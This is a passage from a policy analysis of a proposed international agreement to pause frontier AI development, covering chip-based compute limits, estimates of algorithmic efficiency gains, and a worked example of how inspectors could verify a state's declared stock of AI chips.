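The draft would make such surprises rarer, because it restricts research into faster and more efficient AI chips. The 2015 deal with Iran restricted research on better centrifuges in much the same way. But a ban on new designs doesn't affect chips that already exist, such as Rubin.

### The memory limit

The web version and the November 2025 paper defined a covered cluster by computing capacity alone. In April 2026 the institute added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that without this limit, someone might train a large model across many small undeclared sites, which the draft already forbade but inspectors would have had trouble proving.

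MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and make it need five times as many sites, so it would be easier to discover. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales, and the full study was still unpublished when the post appeared.

The change also has a benefit that the post doesn't mention. It closes most of the gap that the H20 opened in the export rules:

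| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Most chips at an undeclared site, computing limit only | Most chips with both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 | 96 | 107 | 13 |

*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, rates the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running finished models). The think tank was arguing for a ban on H20 sales, but its figure agrees with the memory-bandwidth estimate in the previous section. At that speed, the 107 H20s that the original definition allowed would have done the inference work of 128 H100s, and the 13 that the new one allows would do the work of about 16.

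The drafters knowingly accepted the weakness on inference. Their draft is mainly about training, for which they think memory matters less than speed. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not capable enough for inference to contribute much to superintelligence, but they warned that inference would become harder to monitor as models improved.

Separate limits on memory and arithmetic speed avoid the need to decide how many gigabytes are worth a trillion operations. START I likewise limited warheads and throw-weight separately. But each chip in effect counts at the higher of its two shares, which puts older chips at a disadvantage. Sixteen A100s reach the memory limit with the arithmetic speed of only five H100s. This does little harm in a rule about which sites to declare, but under a cap on national stocks, a party would have to count each A100 as a full H100 for as long as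 memory limited its stock.

### Who can change the numbers

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director-general. The Executive Council oversees it and at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council appoints the director-general for four years and can recall him or her at any time. It makes its own decisions by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

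There are three ways to revise the numbers:

- The technical body can propose changes to definitions and inspection methods, subject to the two vetoes.
- If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.
- The council can amend the articles themselves by consensus. Other parties can make recommendations, but they have no vote.

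Suppose a new training method makes 4-bit arithmetic as good as 8-bit, and the director-general responds by lowering the cluster limit from 16 to 8. If China or the United States objects, the limit returns to 16 a month later. The draft gives parties 120 days for the initial gathering of their chips at declared sites, so an emergency limit could expire before owners had moved any chips. It is also unclear from the text whether a member could use its general veto to end the change sooner, or whether the director-general could reissue it.

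The definition of the H100-equivalent is not on the emergency list. The director-general could lower the number of units that an undeclared site may hold, but could not quickly change how many units a particular chip counts as. If a chip counted as too few, the error would remain until both governments agreed to correct it, and the government that owned more of those chips would have little reason to agree.

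Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, two-thirds of the parties can adjust a weight and bind the rest. Such a rule would be of little use in a council of two, and neither government is likely to let third countries outvote it on its own chips. The veto protects the agreement against a sudden loosening, as the drafters wanted, but it makes outdated numbers just as hard to change.

### The objection that 16 is too low

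When the draft appeared on an online forum, a reader objected that 16 was too low. The largest training runs so far had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 16 bits and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s do about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 1,981 years.

The reader argued that because those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the limit only needed to ensure that an undeclared cluster would take about 50 years to repeat one of them. That gives a limit of about 64 H100s, allowing for training methods to become ten times as efficient.

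One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the target. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/500 of the reader's figure. The drafter also preferred 8-bit speed, which doubles the rate. Together, these differences explain the whole gap between 1,981 years and two years. Another reader added that 16 H100s don't have enough memory for a frontier training run anyway. A trillion parameters would fill 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits, and training needs to store much more than the parameters.

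The underlying disagreement, then, is over whether a model on the scale of today's largest is safe to allow. The drafters chose 10²⁴, a little below what models such as DeepSeek-V3 took (about 3 × 10²⁴), to leave a margin for better training methods. They estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the reader's tenfold allowance would last about two years rather than 50, unless the draft's ban on research slowed progress. The choice of 64 therefore assumes that the ban works very well.

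The next table compares several thresholds by how long a cluster of that size would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, with the drafters' assumptions about precision and utilisation:

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The drafters' possible later revision | 8 | 4 years |
| The draft | 16 | 2 years |
| The reader's proposal | 64 | 6 months |
| US rule of November 2026 on rented chips | 758 | 15 days |
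| Second step of a staged version of the draft | 10,000 | 28 hours |

The American rule isn't meant to prevent any particular training run. The last row comes from an alternative the drafters considered. Parties would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. That would give inspectors time to build capacity, but sites that could finish a banned run in little more than a day would remain undeclared for weeks.

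### Other units based on one chip

Traders and cloud companies also need to add up different chips. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, describe several units that they use:

| Who proposed or uses it | One unit equals | How other chips convert |
|---|---|---|
| CME Group and Silicon Data, for futures contracts | One H100 working at 16 bits for one hour | Preset coefficients |
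| DataCanvas, a Chinese company, for billing | 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits for one hour | By 16-bit speed |
| Tianyi Cloud, part of China Telecom | A reference chip's computing speed times its bandwidth | Depends on the task |

The DataCanvas unit matches the A100's 16-bit speed, so an H100 working for an hour counts as 3.2 units. The DataCanvas and CME units both multiply speed by time, so they measure use, which suits a contract because someone can deliver it and pay for it. The draft's H100-equivalent instead measures what a cluster could do if its owner used it. By the CME definition, the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 281,000 H100-hours at full speed.

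For its national statistics, China adds up chips by their theoretical peak speed at 32 bits, according to Li and colleagues. American officials count by TPP, so the two governments would enter negotiations with different national totals, and no single factor would convert one into the other.

### When data sheets don't compare

All these units except Tianyi Cloud's start from a chip's advertised arithmetic speed. That works fairly well for comparing chips from one maker, which share a design and software, but less well across makers, because two chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory bandwidth, links and utilisation.

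Li and colleagues, at a Shanghai company that operates computing sites, compared two ways of valuing chips against an H100, one projected from data sheets and the other calibrated by measurement. The two values differ by 10.5% for the H200, which is closely related to the H100. They differ by 74% for AMD's MI300X, and by 31% in the opposite direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The number of Ascend 910Bs that count as one MI300X therefore changes by a factor of about 2.5 depending on the method. The choice of method could matter more than anything else in an agreement between two parties that hold mostly chips from different makers.

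The numbers warrant some caution because the company is promoting its own unit, tested it on only ten servers, and acknowledges that nobody can reproduce its calibrated values from the makers' data sheets. However, it rechecked the main data-sheet inputs for the MI300X and H200, so a simple error in those inputs is an unlikely explanation.

Its unit combines five characteristics of a chip, each divided by the H100's value, and corrects the result for delays between linked chips and for heat, faults and load. An algorithm adjusts the weights of the five characteristics until the scores match the relative speeds the company measured on real jobs, so the weights depend on which jobs it measured.

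A simpler score with only two characteristics shows how much the weights can matter:

Score = w × (TPP ÷ H100's TPP) + (1 − w) × (memory bandwidth ÷ H100's memory bandwidth)

The H20 has 0.15 of the H100's TPP and 1.19 times its memory bandwidth. For the A100, the ratios are 0.32 and 0.60. As the weight w on arithmetic falls, the two chips change places:

| Weight on arithmetic (w) | H20 | A100 | Higher score |
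|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | A100 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.37 | A100 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.40 | H20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.46 | H20 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | H20 |

The order reverses at a weight of about 0.78. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a party could hold about 394,000 H20s with the first row's weights but only about 102,000 with the last row's. A party that owned many H20s would argue that training matters most, so arithmetic should get most of the weight. Its rival would argue that inference matters more. Military analysts' scores for tanks had the same weakness, but with chips the parties can at least agree on a set of test jobs and run them.

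The corrections for heat, faults and load would be a mistake in a treaty, though they suit customers, who want to pay only for the computing they receive. A party to the treaty could lower its count by running its chips slowly or leaving a cooling system unrepaired, then restore full speed whenever it chose. START I avoided a similar problem by counting a missile at its full number of warheads even when it carried fewer.

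Checking would also have to work differently under a cap. Li and colleagues designed their spot checks to catch operators who overstate their capacity, because operators earn more that way, but a party under a cap would want to understate it. A speed test can prove that a chip is at least as fast as its owner says, but an owner who wants a low score can make the chip run slowly during the test.

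## Effective training compute as a treaty unit

An H100-equivalent measures what a chip can do, so it does not change when developers find better ways to train models on that chip. To account for these improvements, some researchers multiply the compute used in a training run by a factor for how much methods have improved, and call the result effective training compute. Parties to an AI agreement would care about how capable the other side's models can become, and effective training compute comes closer to measuring that than any hardware unit does.

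### From chips to a training total

Training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, follows from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s do about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The total also follows from the model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a common approximation:

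Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model trains on. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 7.3 trillion tokens also comes to 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who had both the chip figures and the model figures could compare them. Utilisation is the easiest figure to understate, but a developer who claimed 20% instead of 40% would have to explain why the model needed twice as much computing as the chips had supposedly done.

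### The efficiency factor

Effective training compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The factor is 1 at an agreed reference date and rises as methods improve. Suppose the reference date is January 2024 and methods improve threefold a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2026 then counts as 9 × 10²⁵, because a developer using January 2024 methods would have needed nine times as much compute for the same result.

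Measuring the factor directly would require repeating today's largest runs with old methods. Researchers instead estimate it by fitting an equation to the training compute, release dates and test scores of many models, then calculating how much less compute reaches the same score a year later.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted the next word in standard texts. They started from a known relationship in which a model's error falls as its parameters (N) and training text (D) increase:

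Error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year, at a rate they estimated from the data. The computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months, so methods improved 2.8-fold a year, which most people round to three. The first version of the paper gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The conference version widened it to between 2 and 22 months, or an improvement of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

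That work covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and placed all the models on one scale of capability. For each model they assumed:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

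Here k measures how much extra computing helps when methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

To find k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, and they had enough data for only three families of four models each, all from Meta. The result depends heavily on the family:

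| Family used to find k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

### Newer estimates, higher and lower

Aaron Scher, who helped draft the agreement in the previous section, used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score level on a popular benchmark index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year by the median slope and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. The draft agreement, published a month earlier, had assumed threefold.

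In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the full version of the post, a reader objected that two models known for using compute inefficiently had driven the result. Scher removed them, and the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the objection but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and partly because newer models use more compute when they answer.

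Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Ho says the guess might change from day to day. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and can see its internal results, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The newest figure comes from an experiment and is much lower, with efficiency rising 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They caution that some improvements help only in larger runs, and that harder benchmarks, such as coding tests, would have given very different numbers.

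### Three years under a fixed cap

Suppose two states each cap their stock at 100,000 H100-equivalents and neither adds a chip for three years. If each estimate held throughout, better methods would have these effects:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Effective compute after three years (start = 1) | H100s that could then match the original 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han | 3.9 | 25,800 |
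| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 27 | 3,700 |
| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 216 | 463 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1,000 | 100 |
| 16 | MIRI | 4,096 | 24 |

The last row is hard to believe because it would mean that three ordinary eight-chip servers could do the work of a large data centre. Ho and colleagues warned against this kind of extrapolation in 2024. Their trend implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data.

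Scher's figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, rather than progress at the frontier. Catching up is easier because developers can learn from the leading model. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI points out that this reduces the computing needed to match the larger model but doesn't produce a better one. If a cap held back every leading developer, there would be no better model to learn from.

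The catch-up rate matters more for small undeclared sites. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. After three years of threefold annual progress, a year of computing on them would be equivalent to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. After three years of 16-fold annual progress, it would be equivalent to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any training run the drafters and their critics discussed.

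According to Ho, Denain and colleagues, the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year on the capability scale, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year. A gain of 0.55 units would then take nearly two years instead of one, though their range of estimates allows for anything from one to almost six years. A cap would therefore slow progress but not stop it. It would end the growth in training compute, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at about fivefold a year for the largest models.

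A cap might also slow improvement in methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took larger runs. If the most important improvements also save more in larger runs, developers under a cap would gain less from them than past trends suggest. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments were tiny and the researchers extrapolated their results to runs many thousands of times larger.

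### Thresholds in law and company policy

Existing laws use raw training compute, without an efficiency factor. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires developers who exceed it to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will use the same threshold from January 2027. Two earlier American thresholds are not in force, because Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order and California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

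Even raw FLOP needs a definition. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before its release, including later training and the production of synthetic data (text written by another model). Under the vetoed Californian bill, a model that someone trained further with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted as a new one.

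These thresholds go out of date as methods improve. The EU adopted its figure in June 2024. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then two years later a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With sixfold yearly progress, it would need only 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Exceeding the threshold is legal and only gives a developer more duties, much as a nuclear site with more effective kilograms gets more inspections. The article accordingly recommends using thresholds as a first filter and updating them. The accuracy of the number would matter far more under a cap, because exceeding it would be a violation.

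Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests for dangerous capabilities when a model's effective compute increased fourfold. Epoch AI notes that the policy informally estimated that improvements after pre-training raise effective compute threefold a year, but gave no reasoning. At that rate, these improvements alone would trigger new tests after about 15 months. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

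Effective training compute is easier to use inside a company than in a treaty. A company knows its own methods, has records of its training runs and can compare old and new methods on the same tests. It also doesn't have to convince a rival government that the result is right.

### What an inspector would have to know

Two data centres with the same chips, running for the same time at the same utilisation, use the same amount of training compute. Their effective compute could differ several-fold if one developer has better methods or better data. An inspector can't see that difference in the hardware. To calculate it, the inspector would need to know how each developer trained its model, which is among AI companies' most closely guarded information.

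The published estimates avoid this problem by assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho, whose 2024 paper made that assumption, now calls it clearly false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower. In a treaty, the United States and China would each need their own factor, and each would have reason to argue that its methods were poor.

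They would also have to agree on a test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that methods look unimportant when the target is easy, because developers could have reached it with old methods and a little more computing. If the target is hard, new methods seem to account for almost all the progress, since old ones might never have reached it. Scher's results vary in the same way, from 8.6-fold a year for models that score 20 on his index to nearly 30,000-fold a year for those that score 45.

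The measured efficiency gain depends on the baseline as much as on the test. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models with the same modern design. The series gained 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but showed no gain relative to ordinary transformers because its advantage over them stayed at twofold. Both figures are correct, so a state could choose the one that suited it without misreporting anything.

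*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that any test measures efficiency in general. Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise its benchmark scores. Llama 2 trained mostly on random web pages. The essay suggests that Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 easily on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If a treaty used a benchmark to measure efficiency, a model would count as efficient when its training data resembled the benchmark.

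The resulting error would be far larger than the one in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, in which seismologists argued over estimates that were uncertain by a factor of two. After three years, the difference between threefold and 16-fold annual progress is a factor of 152.

### When training is hard to recognise

Effective training compute is difficult to use as a treaty unit partly because training no longer consists of a single long run. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which can look to an inspector like a model answering customers. Companies publish little about how much computing they use at this stage, and Epoch AI reports that none of the main estimates fully captures the gains from it.

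A limit on training compute has to specify whether a distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but there is no saving if the larger model's training counts. Researchers usually leave it out. Under that convention, a party could stay under a per-run limit by training a large model once and then distilling many successors from it, each with little compute. The AI Act's rule on synthetic data closes part of this gap. But an owner may later train on text that its model wrote for customers, and could dispute how much of the compute used to generate that text counts as training.

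Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers. On some benchmarks, the first models trained to reason this way performed as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, but a limit on training compute would not cover it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that running a widely used model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it.

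A limit on the stock of chips avoids these questions, because it applies whatever the chips are doing.

### Lowering a cap on hardware

The parties could therefore state the cap in hardware units and use efficiency estimates only to decide how high to set it and how fast to lower it. Inspectors would still count chips. The two governments would argue about the efficiency factor when negotiating the cap, but not at every inspection.

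The simplest version is a fixed schedule. The next table shows effective capacity after three years, as a multiple of the starting level, if the parties use their full allowance throughout:

| True yearly gain in efficiency | Cap stays the same | Cap halves every year | Cap falls to a third every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 6 | 216 | 27 | 8 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 512 | 152 |

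A schedule based on the 2024 estimate would keep effective capacity constant if progress really were threefold. If it were sixfold, capacity would still grow eightfold, compared with 216-fold under a fixed cap. If it were only 1.57-fold, the parties would have given up most of their capacity unnecessarily.

Such a schedule would be expensive for chip owners. A cap that started at 100,000 H100-equivalents and fell to a third of its previous level each year would be about 3,700 after three years. Owners would have to destroy or lock away 96,300 working H100s, including many that served ordinary customers. Phasing out CFCs was easier because industry had substitutes.

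The parties could instead apply the schedule to the largest permitted training run, for example by lowering the draft agreement's limit from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP over the same period. Owners could then keep their chips for other work, but inspectors would have to check how the chips were used, which is hard because training is difficult to recognise.

A schedule has one political advantage. In a council of two, either government can block a new reduction. If the treaty sets the reductions in advance and both governments must agree to cancel one, either government can use its veto to keep the lower cap. A compromise would be modest automatic cuts, with larger ones only if both governments agreed that methods had improved faster than the schedule assumed.

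To judge how fast methods were improving, the parties could have a joint laboratory train reference models every year with the best published methods and record how much computing they needed to reach a fixed score on agreed tests. Patel and Han have shown that a small version is affordable. At 40% utilisation, one H100 could complete one of their largest runs in about seven hours. A run of 10²³ FLOP, nearer the scale that matters, would take 1,000 H100s about three days.

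Such tests would measure only methods that the laboratory knew about. A party with better secret methods would have a higher factor than the official one, so the official factor would be a minimum. The parties would also have to replace the score from time to time, since models reach the maximum score on most benchmarks within a few years, and they could disagree over each replacement. The laboratory might also speed up progress if it published the most efficient methods it found.

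The third approach is to slow the improvement itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine limits on training with a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence. They propose enforcing the ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Even so, they expect better methods and data to make models trained at the limit more capable by the time an agreement takes effect than such models are today.

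A research ban would have to cover data as well as algorithms. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, better text collections increased efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods increased it 3.7-fold. Much of the work on data consists of extracting text from web pages and filtering it. Companies also do this for ordinary products such as search engines, so it would be hard to forbid without affecting those products.

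A hardware cap would help enforce the ban if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, because some improvements look unimpressive until researchers test them in large experiments. It would do little to prevent discoveries that show up in small runs, such as a better way to filter text, which a researcher could test overnight on a single H100.

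## Inspecting a declared stock of AI chips: a worked example

Any cap on hardware, whether fixed or falling each year, depends on whether each party can check what the other owns. In this example, a state called Norland has agreed to hold no more than one million H100-equivalents, or units, counted by TPP. Norland and its figures are invented, but the methods of checking its stock come from published proposals.

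Norland declares one million chips, all H100s, which is exactly its limit. Eight large sites hold 100,000 chips each, and 20 smaller ones hold 10,000 each. Its register gives every chip's type, serial number, server and site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, point out that a party could declare its clusters without listing every chip, but that a list makes checking easier. The list breaks the national total into a million separate entries, and an inspector can check any of them by going to the rack.

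### Counting the chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. Inspectors visit each site, count the chips and set up cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that states could start doing this immediately if they allowed the visits. Norland's H100s sit eight to a server, so there are 125,000 servers to count. At one minute per server, ten teams working eight-hour days would finish in 26 days.

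Inspectors have to check the register in both directions. They pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, which shows whether declared chips are still where Norland says they are. They also pick racks in the hall and look up their chips in the register, which shows whether a site holds chips that Norland left out. The second check works only if the inspectors know about every room. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its plans while it is still under construction.

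A register also goes out of date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an AI chip lasts about three years. At that rate, Norland replaces 333,000 chips a year, or more than 900 a day. If it updated its register every 90 days, the minimum in MIRI's draft agreement, the last version could be wrong about 82,000 chips, or 8% of the stock. Weekly notices would reduce that to about 6,400.

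Chips might one day report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer reaches the server within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. This would spare Norland many visits. But according to Scher and Thiergart, the method would require new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and the result can be trusted only as far as the key is protected.

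### Confirming what a chip is worth

The label on a chip is part of Norland's declaration, so inspectors need another way to establish the type. This is fairly easy for an H100 because Nvidia sells the chip publicly, so inspectors can buy some and compare them with chips from Norland's racks. Baker and colleagues consider such comparisons good enough for an approximate check of a chip's specifications.

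A chip that Norland designed for its own use would have no counterpart on the market. For a precise answer, Baker and colleagues propose opening samples. A laboratory strips a chip layer by layer, scans each layer with an electron microscope and works out from the circuits how many operations the chip can do in one clock cycle. It measures the clock speed separately, for instance from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Then:

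Peak speed = operations per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

A chip that does 500,000 operations per cycle at two billion cycles per second reaches 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, slightly more than an H100 does at 16 bits.

Chip companies already use these techniques to find manufacturing faults and to settle disputes over patents and designs. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, a laboratory could strip a separate copy of the chip down to each layer, which would destroy up to 100 chips. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, 100 chips would cost $3 million, compared with $30 billion for Norland's whole stock. Scanning would add to the cost, but the laboratory would need to do it only once for each type of chip.

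Inspectors could also run speed tests, as the American laboratories that check chips before export do. A test establishes only a chip's minimum speed, while an examination of its circuits shows the maximum. If the two figures are close, the parties have little room to disagree about the chip's speed.

Sometimes they won't be close. For example, a scan of an H20 might find circuits that Nvidia has switched off, and the treaty would have to specify whether those count.

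A mistake about a type's value affects every chip of that type in the same direction, just as an error in the bias correction for Soviet nuclear tests would shift every yield estimate. If a fifth of Norland's allowance consisted of a domestic chip that the conversion table undervalued by 10%, the error would be about 20,000 units. Checking more chips would not reveal it, because each one would match the table.

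### How many chips to check

Inspectors can read the serial numbers of a million chips, but they can't examine every chip closely. So they have to take a sample, as New START's inspectors did with missiles.

Suppose some of the chips that Norland declares as H100s are really B200s, which are worth 2.3 units. Each of them hides 1.3 units. To hide 5% of the cap, or 50,000 units, Norland would have to misdeclare 50,000 ÷ 1.3 = 38,462 chips, or about 3.8% of its stock. A chip picked at random then has a 96.2% chance of being a real H100. If s is the share of misdeclared chips and n is the number of chips checked, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is:

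Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the formula gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0385) = 76.4, so 77 checks are enough. The size of the stock hardly matters. If Norland had ten million chips and misdeclared the same share, 77 checks would still be enough.

| Share of the cap hidden | True type of the misdeclared chips | Number misdeclared | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
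|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B200 (2.3 units) | 76,923 | 38 | 58 |
| 5% | B200 (2.3 units) | 38,462 | 77 | 118 |
| 1% | B200 (2.3 units) | 7,692 | 388 | 597 |
| 0.1% | B200 (2.3 units) | 769 | about 3,900 | about 6,000 |
| 5% | Rubin (8.8 units) | 6,410 | 466 | 717 |

The last row shows that faster chips make inspection harder. Declaring a Rubin as an H100 hides six times as many units as declaring a B200 as an H100, so the same excess involves far fewer chips and takes six times as many checks to find. Inspectors would need a bigger sample each time a faster chip came out, even if the cap stayed the same.

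These numbers depend on three assumptions: that inspectors choose at random from the whole register, that Norland can't change anything once it learns their choice, and that a check always distinguishes a B200 from an H100. Inspectors can easily break the first by accident, because chips of one type usually share a server. Opening ten servers and checking all eight chips in each gives 80 checks but only about as much information as checking one chip in each, so the chance of detection is 32%, not 95%. Inspectors should take one chip from each of 77 servers, and their sample has to cover all 28 sites, since one large site could hold all 38,462 misdeclared chips.

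If a check recognised a B200 only 80% of the time, the inspectors would need 96 checks instead of 77. False positives are a more awkward problem. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of real H100s, an honest Norland would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm in 77 checks. A first positive result should therefore lead to a closer examination, such as opening the chip, before anyone makes an accusation.

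The chance of detecting a false declaration also depends on how long it lasts. If the inspectors spread their 77 checks evenly over a year, only about 19 would fall within a given three-month period, so the inspectors would have roughly an even chance of detecting a false declaration that lasted that long.

A mixed stock can make inspection easier. If Norland declared 540,000 H100s and 200,000 B200s, which also add up to a million units, it would have no reason to pass off an H100 as a B200, so inspectors could concentrate on the chips declared as H100s. The same 38,462 misdeclared chips would make up 7.1% of that group, and 41 checks would be enough.

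### Estimating what the chips did

If the agreement also limited how Norland used its chips, for example by banning training runs above a certain size, inspectors would have to estimate how many operations the chips had performed and compare that estimate with the work Norland had declared.

They could start from time. In 90 days, one of Norland's large sites has 216 million chip-hours available (100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours). Suppose it declares work that took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspectors convert this into chip-hours:

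Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 175 million chip-hours and leaves 41 million unexplained. At 50%, which Baker and colleagues say developers commonly reach in training, 76 million are unexplained. But the site may have done only the declared work and run at 32%. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. Assuming a high figure therefore makes an inefficient operator look guilty, and assuming a low one leaves room for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what is achievable for each kind of job and helping inefficient operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

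The method also depends on the declared work being real, which inspectors could test by sampling again. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals. The inspectors pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them on computers they trust and check whether the result approximately matches the later copy. Researchers have tried this only in limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues don't claim that it would expose every false record.

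Electricity offers a second estimate:

Total FLOP = energy used × FLOP per unit of energy

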